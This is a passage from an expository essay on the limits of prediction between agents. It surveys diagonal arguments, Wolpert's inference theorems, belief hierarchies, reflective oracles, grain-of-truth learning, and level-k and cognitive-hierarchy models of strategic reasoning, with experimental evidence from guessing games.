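She refuses if the predictor answers "accept" and accepts if it answers "refuse". The predictor is therefore either wrong about her or never answers, in which case she never acts. This is true even if the predictor has unlimited memory and knows her code perfectly.

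The proof depends on the premise that the buyer sees the prediction and defies it. There are four ways in which she could respond to a yes-or-no prediction, and only one of them makes a correct prediction impossible:

| The buyer's rule | Told "accept" | Told "refuse" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Accepts | Accepts | "Accept" |
| Always refuse | Refuses | Refuses | "Refuse" |
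| Do as predicted | Accepts | Refuses | Either |
| Defy the prediction | Refuses | Accepts | None |

A predictor that seals its answer in an envelope can also be right about a buyer who wants to defy it, as long as she can't work out the answer. Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, states that an agent can defy a predictor only if it knows how the predictor works and has enough computing power to anticipate the predictor's conclusion.

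He adds that defiance can lead to no prediction instead of a false one. Some predictors announce only what they have proved, by methods that never prove anything false. The defiant buyer would falsify any prediction such a predictor announced about her, so it never finds a proof of what she will do and makes no prediction.

Nesov proposes that agents use this against themselves. Demski and Garrabrant's agent, which was certain of its own action, divided by zero when it considered the alternatives. An agent that reasons by proof has a similar problem. In Newcomb's problem, it might look for statements such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" and "if I take both, I get $1,000", and pick the act with the better result. But in logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so if the agent will take both boxes, "if I take one box, I get nothing" is also true. An agent that happens to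 prove this statement first will take both boxes, which makes the statement true.

Nesov's remedy is to have the agent do something else if, within a set number of steps, it finds a proof of what it is going to do. If its reasoning never proves anything false, it will never have to apply this rule. A proof that it will take both boxes, for example, would cause it to take one, which would make the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore can't discover its own choice during those steps, but it can still prove what would follow from each choice.

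The rule has to apply for enough steps. Suppose the genuine proofs about the payoffs have length *L* at most, and the agent also finds a spurious proof of that length that one box brings nothing. It can't get both $1,000,000 and nothing, so the two proofs together show that it won't take one box. That combined proof is only a little longer than 2*L*, so a rule that covers all proofs of that length also excludes the spurious one. In the comments, endoself points out that the number of steps is part of the agent's code, so raising it could make the proofs longer too. Nesov agrees that this could happen and replies that the method needs a bound on *L* that holds even for the higher number.

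### Can two agents predict each other?

*Diagonalization*, habryka's November 2025 post about dealing with a more competent adversary, claimed that if one agent can predict another, the second can't predict the first. The proof used rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A predicts that B will play rock, and so plays paper. B predicts the paper and plays scissors, so A's prediction was wrong.

Nesov replied in the comments that this holds only if one of the agents diagonalises the other. He said that agents can reason about each other, and about each other's predictions, without an infinite regress, and he doubted there was any useful way to rank them by size. He mentioned the Agent Simulates Predictor puzzle, in which the more powerful agent does better by staying predictable to a weaker one.

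habryka accepted the correction and revised the post. The new version claims only that two agents can't both predict each other perfectly and both exploit their predictions, in a zero-sum game "without nash equilibria". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Rock-paper-scissors does have one, in which both players choose at random with equal probabilities, so the phrase must refer to equilibria without randomising. With that reading, the proof works. If each agent correctly predicts the other's move and plays the best reply to it, the two moves form an equilibrium of this kind, and rock-paper-scissors has none.

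The result depends on the best-reply assumption. Two programs that always play rock can hold each other's code, predict each other perfectly and draw every game. In a game that has an equilibrium without randomising, the agents can even use their predictions to choose their moves. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can each predict that the other will keep left, and keep left for that reason.

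Kosoy claims in her AXRP interview that we cannot predict agents who are predicting us, which is much like habryka's original claim. This may hold for the learning agents she has in mind, which must be able to compute all their hypotheses and may face an environment that computes more than they do. It is not true of agents in general, as the two rock players show.

### Popper, MacKay and Wolpert

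In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine cannot answer every question about its own future, even in a world of classical physics. One of his reasons is that the machine's record of its own state always lags behind, as the twelve-switch agent's snapshots did. The limit applies to prediction from inside the system, so it doesn't show that the future is undetermined. A machine outside the system might predict it perfectly.

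In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), D. M. MacKay argues that no complete description of a person's future brain state has an unconditional claim on her assent. Suppose the buyer's brain works like clockwork, and a scientist who has examined it predicts that she will accept. If the prediction assumes that she never hears of it, it may be out of date as soon as she believes it, because believing it changes her brain. The scientist could instead look for a prediction that will be correct if she believes it. But that prediction describes her brain correctly only if she believes it, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. The scientist, and anyone else who doesn't tell her the prediction, can still be right about what she will do.

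David Wolpert replaced arguments of this kind with theorems. In a footnote to *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), he criticises earlier informal work for claiming that nobody can make a prediction that accounts for its own effect on the person who learns it, when control engineers routinely account for such effects. This criticism doesn't undermine MacKay's conclusion, because MacKay grants that such predictions are possible and denies only that the agent is bound to accept them.

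Wolpert defines an inference device as a pair of functions, X and Y, over the set of all possible histories of the universe. X is the device's setup, which includes the question it has to answer. Y is its conclusion, yes or no. The device infers a quantity if, for each value that the quantity can have, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "does it have this value?". Observation, prediction and memory all fit this definition. Wolpert's later paper gives a minimal example with only three possible histories, which we can read as a weather forecast:

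| History | Question | Answer | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be clear?" | Yes | Clear |
| b | "Will it be cloudy?" | No | Clear |
| c | "Will it be clear?" | No | Cloudy |

The device infers the weather, because its answer to either question is right in every history where that question comes up. This standard is lenient, since the question about clouds only comes up under a clear sky. A lenient standard makes the impossibility results stronger, because they apply even to devices that are right by accident.

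The first theorem is that every device has some yes-or-no quantity that it cannot infer. One such quantity is the device's own answer. If asked "Will your answer be no?", the device is wrong whether it says yes or no. The theorem holds however much computing power and time the device has, and even if its program already contains the correct answer. Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future from the present. According to Wolpert, no such intellect could exist inside the universe, even if the universe were a giant clock. A team of devices with an overseer that picks the right one for each question has the same limit, because the team is itself a device.

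The contradiction here comes from the question, as it came from the defiant buyer in the earlier example, so the device needn't be contrary. But the theorem guarantees only one failure for each device, on a question about the device's own answer. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity with at least two values, some device infers it.

The second theorem is that two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions. Two devices are distinguishable if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. In the example in Wolpert's later paper, someone asks Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes", and asks Alice whether Bob is not thinking "yes". If both are right, Bob's answer is yes exactly when Alice's is yes, and Alice's is yes exactly when Bob's is no, which is a contradiction. The proof needs distinguishability because without it the two questions might never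 come up in the same history. In any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others.

The theorem is much narrower than habryka's original claim, though it sounds similar. It concerns the answers Bob and Alice give to the questions, and each must be able to handle every yes-or-no question about the other's answer. It doesn't rule out Bob and Alice both correctly predicting what the other will pay for a house, as long as what each pays can vary separately from their answers.

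## Agents that model each other exactly

To describe two people who correctly predict each other, game theorists look for a fixed point, which is a set of beliefs that still holds after everyone has acted on it. This spares them from working through every level of "she thinks that he thinks". The two drivers on the narrow road, who both keep left, are at a fixed point. A fixed point can take very little memory to store, but somebody has to find it, and the players have to end up at the same one.

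### Harsanyi's types

Harsanyi replaced the ladder with a single probability distribution over types. A player's type is everything private about them that matters in the game, including what they believe about the other players. Suppose the buyer in the house sale is either keen on the house or cool about it, and the seller is either pressed for money or relaxed. Chance determines their types, with the probabilities in the table below. Both know these probabilities, but each sees only their own type.

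| | Seller pressed | Seller relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer keen | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Buyer cool | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A keen buyer knows that she is in the top row, which has a total probability of 0.4, so she is 0.3/0.4 = 75% sure that the seller is pressed. A cool buyer is 33% sure. By the same calculation on the columns, a pressed seller is 60% sure that the buyer is keen, and a relaxed seller is 20% sure.

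These are the first-order beliefs. We get the second-order beliefs by replacing each type of seller with what that type believes. The keen buyer thinks there is a 75% chance that the seller is 60% sure she is keen, and a 25% chance that he is only 20% sure.

Her third-order belief is about what he thinks she believes about him. A pressed seller thinks there is a 60% chance that she is 75% sure he is pressed, and a 40% chance that she is 33% sure. A relaxed seller puts those chances at 20% and 80%. The keen buyer thinks there is a 75% chance that he holds the pressed seller's view and a 25% chance that he holds the relaxed seller's. She can work out even her thousandth-order belief from the same four numbers, and she needs to store only three of them because they add up to 1.

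The counting argument still applies here, because a type leaves out most of a player's state. A keen buyer is in the top row regardless of the rest of her state.

Both players have to know the table. It has no column for a pressed seller who is 90% sure that the buyer is keen, perhaps because of something he overheard. The modeller can add one, but then the buyer needs a probability for it, and a buyer with unusual views about what the seller overheard needs another row. These additions may never end.

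In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed that they do by building a universal type space, which has a type for every coherent ladder of beliefs, meaning one whose levels agree. For example, the keen buyer believes the seller is pressed with probability 75%. Her second-order belief agrees with this because it splits 75 to 25 between a pressed seller's opinion and a relaxed seller's, whereas a 50 to 50 split would make her ladder incoherent.

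Under mild technical conditions, a complete ladder is equivalent to one probability distribution over the basic facts and the other player's complete ladder. If S is the set of basic facts, T the set of types, and Δ stands for "all probability distributions over", then

T ≅ Δ(S × T).

The set of types appears on both sides of the equation, so it is also a fixed point. The ladders of beliefs already include beliefs about ladders, so there are no further levels to add. But most types don't fit in any finite memory, because even a first-order belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and there are more such numbers than finite descriptions.

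Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a limit that applies even to agents with infinite memory. Their *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006) starts from the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." They use "assume" to mean believing something and its consequences, and nothing more.

Suppose Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. She takes him to assume that she believes this, so the assumption she attributes to him is true. Since she knows her own beliefs, she must believe that his assumption is right, which contradicts what we supposed. Now suppose she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong. Then the assumption she attributes to him is false, and since she knows her own beliefs, she must believe that it is wrong, which is again a contradiction. Nobody can therefore have the beliefs that the sentence gives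 to Ann.

The theorem shows that every model of what two players might believe has a hole of this kind if the players can reason about the model in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and" and "every". Some statement about one player is true somewhere in the model, but the other player never assumes it.

Counting the types shows part of the difficulty. Suppose each player needs a type for every non-empty set of the other's types that they might assume. If Ann has two types, Bob needs three, so Ann needs seven, and then Bob needs 127. Counting only the sets that first-order logic can describe doesn't remove the difficulty, because the set that causes the contradiction is one of them. Mertens and Zamir's result avoids the contradiction because it guarantees a type for every coherent hierarchy of probabilities, which is a weaker condition than having a type for every statement about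 beliefs.

### The grain of truth

A table of types shows which beliefs are consistent with each other, but not how anyone would come to hold them. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether players could learn such beliefs by playing the same game repeatedly.

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, where a strategy gives the probability of every act after every possible history. The players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always play a best reply to them. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players' predictions become accurate, and that their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, as long as their beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The proof also works under a slightly weaker condition,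 in which each player's beliefs give positive probability to anything that can happen under the real strategies.

The grain can be small. Suppose the buyer gives the seller's real strategy a probability of 1/1,024. However long they play, her total surprise will be at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than that of someone who knew his strategy from the start. If she gives it zero probability, there may be no such limit.

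It is difficult to find a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same set. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

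Some strategies cooperate until a fixed round, which may be "never", or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects one of these strategies should cooperate until the other's defection seems close enough, then defect first. That reply is also one of these strategies, so the set is closed under best replies. If we add tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the set is no longer closed, because the best reply may now be outside it. Adding that reply too changes what the other player should believe, which changes the other player's best reply, and so on.

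AIXI has the same problem, even though its set of hypotheses is far larger. It considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so, as Meulemans and colleagues explain, its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI. When two AIXIs interact, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem doesn't apply, and their predictions of each other need not improve. The time-limited learner that Kosoy described has a similar problem.

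Later theorems made the problem look hopeless. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, review the main ones. John Nachbar's results, from 1997 and 2005, cover repeated games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. No set of strategies for such a game can meet all of these conditions:

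- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that sticks to acts the random one plays with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best reply in the set.

Roughly, if Ann has a good deterministic strategy, a simple change to it gives Bob a strategy that beats hers every time. If Ann can also learn to predict Bob's strategy, she would do better by switching to a different one, so her original strategy wasn't good after all.

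Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) added a tiny random amount to each payoff in the game of matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails look exactly equally good, and the random amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero. So the players stop randomising, and anyone who can predict a player who doesn't randomise can exploit them. Either the players fail to predict each other, or they aren't acting rationally on their predictions.

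### An oracle that answers questions about its own users

In the theory of computing, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, can tell whether any ordinary program will halt. A summary by the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explains that a halting oracle can't predict a program that also has a halting oracle, because that program could look up the prediction and do the opposite.

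Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can handle questions about its own users. Each question names a probability *p* and a program that outputs either 0 or 1. The program can flip coins and consult the oracle. The question is whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*, and the oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than *p*, the answer is "yes".
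- If it is less than *p*, the answer is "no".
- If it is exactly *p*, either answer is allowed, and the oracle may choose at random.

This program tries to contradict the oracle:

```
def M():
    if oracle(M, 1/2) == 'yes':
        return 0
    return 1
```

Let *a* be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If 1 − *a* were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "yes", which would make 1 − *a* equal to 0. If 1 − *a* were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer "no", which would make 1 − *a* equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *a* must be exactly 1/2. The rules allow a random answer in that case, so an oracle that flips a fair coin is consistent.

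Asking more often doesn't help the program. Suppose it asks the same question twice, gets two independent answers, and outputs 1 only if both are "no". If *a* is the probability of a "yes", the program outputs 1 with probability (1 − *a*)². This falls continuously from 1 to 0 as *a* rises from 0 to 1, so it must equal 1/2 at some point, here when *a* is about 0.29. An oracle that never randomised could only use *a* = 0 or *a* = 1, and both give wrong answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can obey the rules for all such questions at once.

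The program still does the opposite of whatever answer the oracle gives, so the oracle correctly predicts only the probability of each act, not the act itself.

An agent with such an oracle can make a decision by asking one question. Suppose it must choose between act 0 and act 1, whose expected payoffs are u₀ and u₁, both between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

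and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If standing firm is worth 0.8 to the buyer and giving way is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the answer is "yes" and she stands firm. If the two acts are worth the same, the probability is exactly 1/2, and the oracle may pick for her.

The program estimates the payoffs by simulating the world, including the other agents. Each of those agents decides by asking the oracle one question, so the simulation ends, whereas two agents that simulated each other would run forever.

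Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents that choose this way play a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of an ordinary one-round game comes from some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

### Learning with the oracle's help

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to build the kind of set that the grain-of-truth problem requires. It contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. If a program might never finish, the oracle fills in the missing probabilities. A weighted average of all these environments is also in the set, and a program with the oracle can find the best action under that average. An agent that learns this way can therefore have the correct model of another agent of the same kind among its hypotheses.

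This still doesn't guarantee good play when the agents don't know what game they are in. In one of their examples, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and wins when the coins match. The other always shows heads. The first wins two rounds in three, but could win every round by always showing heads. The second could also win every round, by repeating tails, tails, heads.

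Neither finds out, because each started out almost certain that any change to its routine would end its rewards for good. Both have a grain of truth, and both correctly predict what happens while they keep to their routines, but they never learn what would happen if they did something else.

Thompson sampling solves this by making the agents explore. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true for a while before picking again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1. The agents may still not cooperate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so whether the agents cooperate depends on their prior beliefs and on chance.

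Wyeth and colleagues say the earlier work never fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and their version fills that gap. They construct beliefs that give some weight to every strategy a program with the oracle can compute. Players who start with these beliefs and know the rules of a repeated game come to play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to explore at random or know that the others are learning by Bayes' rule.

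Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the set fails his condition about deterministic strategies. The set includes a strategy that queries the oracle in round *t* about what the *t*-th program on a list would do, and then does the opposite. No deterministic strategy in the set can always choose acts that this one might play.

Foster and Young's argument fails here because the payoffs must be computable, which rules out adding arbitrary random amounts to them. The oracle can also adjust the probabilities it fills in until two acts have exactly the same value, but this is a less satisfying answer because real payoffs are unlikely to produce exact ties.

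### Beliefs about a universe with the agent in it

All these agents are decoupled. Meulemans and colleagues criticise this kind of agent and propose embedded agents instead, which have beliefs about whole universes. A universe here gives the probabilities of the agent's next act and next observation after any history. The agent's overall forecast, ρ, is an average over many universes, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

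Because universes also make predictions about the agent, it learns from its own acts. After a history *h* and an act *a*, the weight *w* of a universe λ becomes

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Suppose two programs by the same maker are about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. One of them thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two universes. In the friendly universe, the maker's programs each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other, and in the hostile one each cooperates 10% of the time. Before it acts, the program gives the other a 50% chance of cooperating. If it cooperates, its probability of being in the friendly universe rises to 90%, and its estimate of the chance that the other cooperates rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it defects, that estimate falls to 18%.

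Suppose mutual cooperation scores 3, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 5, and cooperating against a defector 0. Cooperation is then worth 0.82 × 3 = 2.46, and defection 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.72, so the program cooperates. An agent that learned only from what it observed would keep its estimate at 1/2, value cooperation at 1.5 and defection at 3, and defect.

Whether the program is right to cooperate is disputed. Its act is evidence about the other program but has no effect on it. Causal decision theory counts only effects, so it recommends defection. Meulemans and colleagues choose evidential decision theory, which also counts evidence, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation.

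In my example, new evidence also matters less as the game is repeated. If both programs have cooperated in 90 of the first 100 rounds, they are almost certainly in the friendly universe, and one more act will hardly change that probability.

According to the convergence theorem, the agent's forecast of the whole future, including its own acts, approaches the true probabilities if ρ contains a grain of truth about the real universe. ρ contains a grain of truth if, for some constant *c* > 0, it gives every history at least *c* times its true probability.

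This is a demanding assumption, because the real universe includes an agent that acts on ρ. Changing the agent's prior beliefs can change how it acts, and so change the universe those beliefs have to cover. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the assumption with reflective oracles, and also with their own construction, a universal predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can themselves use.

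To choose a best reply, the agent must also give every possible history some positive probability. Otherwise it would face the same division by zero as Demski and Garrabrant's agent with the $5 and $10 bills. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to prevent this.

Planning for an endless future would be a huge task, so Meulemans and colleagues also describe a *k*-step planner. It works out the best actions for the next *k* steps and uses its self-model to predict what it will do after that. If *k* is 3, the self-model gradually learns to predict the actions that three-step planning produces. Planning three steps ahead with that self-model is then as good as planning six, and the self-model can learn to predict the resulting actions too. Under further assumptions, the planner comes to act as if it planned without limit.

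### What a bounded agent can use

The planner may be the most practical of these ideas, because it replaces some planning with a forecast of the agent's own behaviour. It builds on the agent in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), which plans one step ahead and keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Catt and colleagues tested a computable approximation of that agent against a similar approximation of AIXI. The self-predicting agent did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

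Reflective oracles are harder to use, because no program can compute one. Leike and colleagues show that a program can approach one in the limit. It guesses answers to the first *k* questions, runs the programs involved for *k* steps to check that the guesses are consistent, and then moves on to *k* + 1. If it can't extend its guesses consistently, it goes back and changes earlier ones. Every answer eventually settles, but the user can't tell when, so an answer may still change after someone has used it.

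If a finite set of programs ask the oracle only about each other, at most *B* times each, we can find consistent answers without taking a limit. For *n* questions, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players, and any Nash equilibrium of that game gives consistent answers. For two people who ask one question each, six imaginary players are enough. The buyer can therefore look for a fixed point directly, without an oracle, if she can describe the negotiation as a small game.

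Agents with reflective oracles still have to reach the same equilibrium. Two drivers who share an oracle will both keep left or both keep right, depending on which equilibrium it selects. But if their oracles differ, one driver may keep left while the other keeps right, and they will crash even though each oracle is consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that everyone has the same oracle, but suggest that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

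### Models that leave some things open

Vanessa Kosoy regards the shared oracle as a kind of cheating, because it selects an equilibrium for every possible game in advance. Real agents would need some way to settle on an equilibrium, such as negotiation. She also doubts that reflective oracles would help an agent understand complicated things other than agents like itself.

Her alternative allows an agent to use what it knows about another agent without being able to simulate it. An incomplete model captures what the agent knows and leaves the rest open. For example, the agent might know that two coins always land on different sides but have no probability for which one lands heads. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution, but this incomplete model is the set of all distributions in which the coins always differ. It is true if the real distribution is in the set. The agent's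 prior therefore needs to include only a true constraint on the other agent, which is much easier than including its exact strategy.

An agent with such a model can't simply maximise its expected payoff, because different distributions in the set give different expectations. Kosoy proposes that it choose the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the expected payoff it loses by not knowing the real distribution.

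Suppose the buyer can make one offer for the house, which is worth $20,000 to her. She knows that the seller will accept $18,000, but has no idea how likely he is to accept $16,000. If she offers $18,000, she gains $2,000, but she would have gained $4,000 from the lower offer if he was certain to accept it, so her worst regret is $2,000. If she offers $16,000 and he was certain to refuse, she misses the $2,000 she would have gained from the higher offer, so her worst regret is the same. Flipping a coin between the two offers halves her worst regret to $1,000.

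The buyer has randomised without using an oracle or predicting the seller. In Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesianism, the agent keeps the sets of distributions but maximises its worst-case expected payoff, so the buyer here would offer $18,000.

Minimising regret has its own drawback. After new information arrives, the rule may recommend something different from the original plan, so the agent has to choose its entire strategy at the start and stick to it. Kosoy presented the approach as a research programme, and the guarantee she hoped for was still unproved. Under that guarantee, if one of the agent's incomplete models is true, the agent would eventually have no more regret than that model makes unavoidable. A buyer who made many such offers would eventually do at most $1,000 worse per offer than someone who knew how likely the sellers were to accept.

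## Stopping the nesting at a finite depth

An agent that can't find a fixed point, or can't count on others to reach the same one, can use a simpler method called truncation. It follows "she thinks that he thinks" for a few steps and then stops. It puts a simple assumption at the bottom, for instance that the other person picks at random, and works upwards from there. Each model contains only a shallower one, so no model has to contain itself.

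Game theorists describe the result in levels. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as picking at random, and has no model of anyone. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. A level-1 player's model of the others has a nesting depth of zero, because the players in it model no one, so a player's level is one more than the depth of her model.

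### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In a game that economists often use to study depth, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is about 50. A level-1 player therefore guesses 33.3, a level-2 player guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general, a level-*k* player guesses

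50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which approaches zero as *k* grows. Zero for everyone is the game's only Nash equilibrium, because in any other case the players with the highest guess could improve their chances by lowering it.

These figures leave out the player's own effect on the average. In a group of 16, a level-1 player who allows for it should guess 32.6 instead of 33.3.

The assumption about level 0 matters less at higher levels. If level-0 players all picked 100, the next three levels would guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6. The gap between these guesses and the earlier ones, which started from 50, shrinks by a third at each level, from 50 at level 0 to 14.8 at level 3. But if the target were four-thirds of the average, a mistake about level 0 would grow by a third at each level until the guesses reached 100. Whether an agent can safely stop after a few levels therefore depends on how much the best reply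 changes when the model below it changes.

Level-*k* players have a peculiar view of other people. A level-5 player thinks that everyone else is at level 4, although there may be hardly anyone there. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, propose that players instead expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution,

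f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

where τ is the average level. A level-*k* player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her and believes that nobody else is at her level or above. She therefore thinks that the share of players at a lower level *h* is

f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

Suppose τ is 1.5. A level-2 player then thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. The two models give these guesses:

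| Level | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess | Share of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |

Level-*k* guesses keep falling towards zero with each step of reasoning, but cognitive-hierarchy guesses settle at about 22.3, because even the players who reason furthest expect many others to reason only a little. There is little reason to take a fifth step, since it would change the guess by less than half a point.

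In both models, each player believes that everyone else reasons through fewer steps. Camerer and colleagues defend this partly as ordinary overconfidence. They also tried a version in which players realise that others may be at their own level, but it fitted the data worse and required finding a fixed point at every level, which truncation was supposed to avoid.

### How deep people go

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game in a classroom with ten groups of 15 to 18 people. The target was two-thirds of the average in four groups, half in three and four-thirds in three. Each group played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13 at the time), and saw everyone's guesses on the blackboard after each round.

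The average first guess in the two-thirds groups was 36.7, and none of the 67 players chose zero. When the target was two-thirds or half of the average, almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 guess, and few fell between those two. At most a tenth of the players in any version went to level 3 or beyond. The clusters moved when the target changed, which would be hard to explain if people were choosing favourite numbers.

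Level 2 was also about the right depth. Two-thirds of the actual average was about 25, so a guess of 22.2 came close to winning. Someone who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium and guessed zero would have done much worse.

Guesses fell over the four rounds, but Nagel found little sign that people were learning to think further ahead. If we count steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remains the most common depth in every later round. In the two-thirds groups, 31% of guesses were at that depth in round two, 46% in round three and 48% in round four. The half groups had more deep guesses in the last round, with 21% beyond three steps. But the averages were so low by then that a step covered less than a point, so these guesses may not reflect deeper reasoning.

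Nagel's own explanation doesn't require players to reason more deeply over time. Players who had aimed too high relative to the previous round's average aimed lower the next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher. This pattern fits 73% of the changes by players who hadn't just won.

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 data sets from guessing games of this kind. The estimates had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, but they varied widely. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for people of about eighty, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled the estimate in one version of the game, though the margin of error was wide.

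They then fitted the model to 60 other games in five data sets. The median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The model fitted better than Nash equilibrium in all five sets, but it did badly in three games where many people chose the equilibrium action even though no number of steps leads to it.

Shallow reasoning can bring a group close to equilibrium. In one of these games, people decide at the same time whether to enter a market with limited room. Staying out pays 0.5, and entering pays 1 if there is room for everyone who enters and nothing if there isn't. Suppose there is room for 30% of a large group. Level-0 players enter half the time, and level-1 players stay out because they expect half the group to enter. Level-2 players expect only 20% to enter, so they enter. Deeper players expect too many entrants and stay out. With τ at 1.5, about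 36% of the group enters. When there is room for 70%, about 64% enters. Daniel Kahneman saw real groups come this close without communicating and wrote that to a psychologist "it looks like magic".

None of these figures measures how deeply people *can* reason. Someone who guesses 22 may be capable of ten steps but expect everyone else to stop after one. *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher order* describes an experiment in which people played the Mod game, a large variant of rock-paper-scissors, against programs that model their opponents. Earlier evidence suggested that people don't spontaneously reason about what others believe about their thoughts in such games, but judging by the title, playing against these programs can lead them to do so.

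Later work supports some of the cognitive-hierarchy model and revises the rest. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (2017), Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona had some people play games and others predict their choices. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who best-respond to them, the kind of mixture Camerer and colleagues assumed. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) treats the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a broader model in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they would reduce their payoff more. Its experiments showed clear evidence of such mistakes, but people underestimated others in only some of the games. The assumption that people believe nobody else thinks as deeply as they do is therefore a useful approximation for some games but does not hold in general.

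In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated agents of different depths in four competitive games to find out how much each extra level of nesting helps. They count depth in orders of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. A zero-order agent responds to what its opponent has done so far. A first-order agent also considers what the opponent wants and expects, and a second-order agent takes into account that the opponent may be reasoning about it in the same way.

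In a follow-up, *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), the agents traded with each other. First-order agents made better offers than zero-order ones, and second-order agents did better still because they considered the competing offers others might make. Beyond the second order, the gains diminished, as they had in the more abstract games. A zero-order agent already responds to others, so it is closer to level 1 than to level 0, and a second-order agent is at about level 3. The useful depth in the simulations was therefore slightly greater than the depth most of Nagel's players used.

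### Planning with nested beliefs

A guess is a single choice, but an agent often has to act repeatedly, learn from what it sees and allow for others learning too. A standard model for a single agent that acts and learns over time is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent can't see the state of the world directly, so it keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every act and observation, and uses them to plan. A POMDP can represent other agents only as noise.

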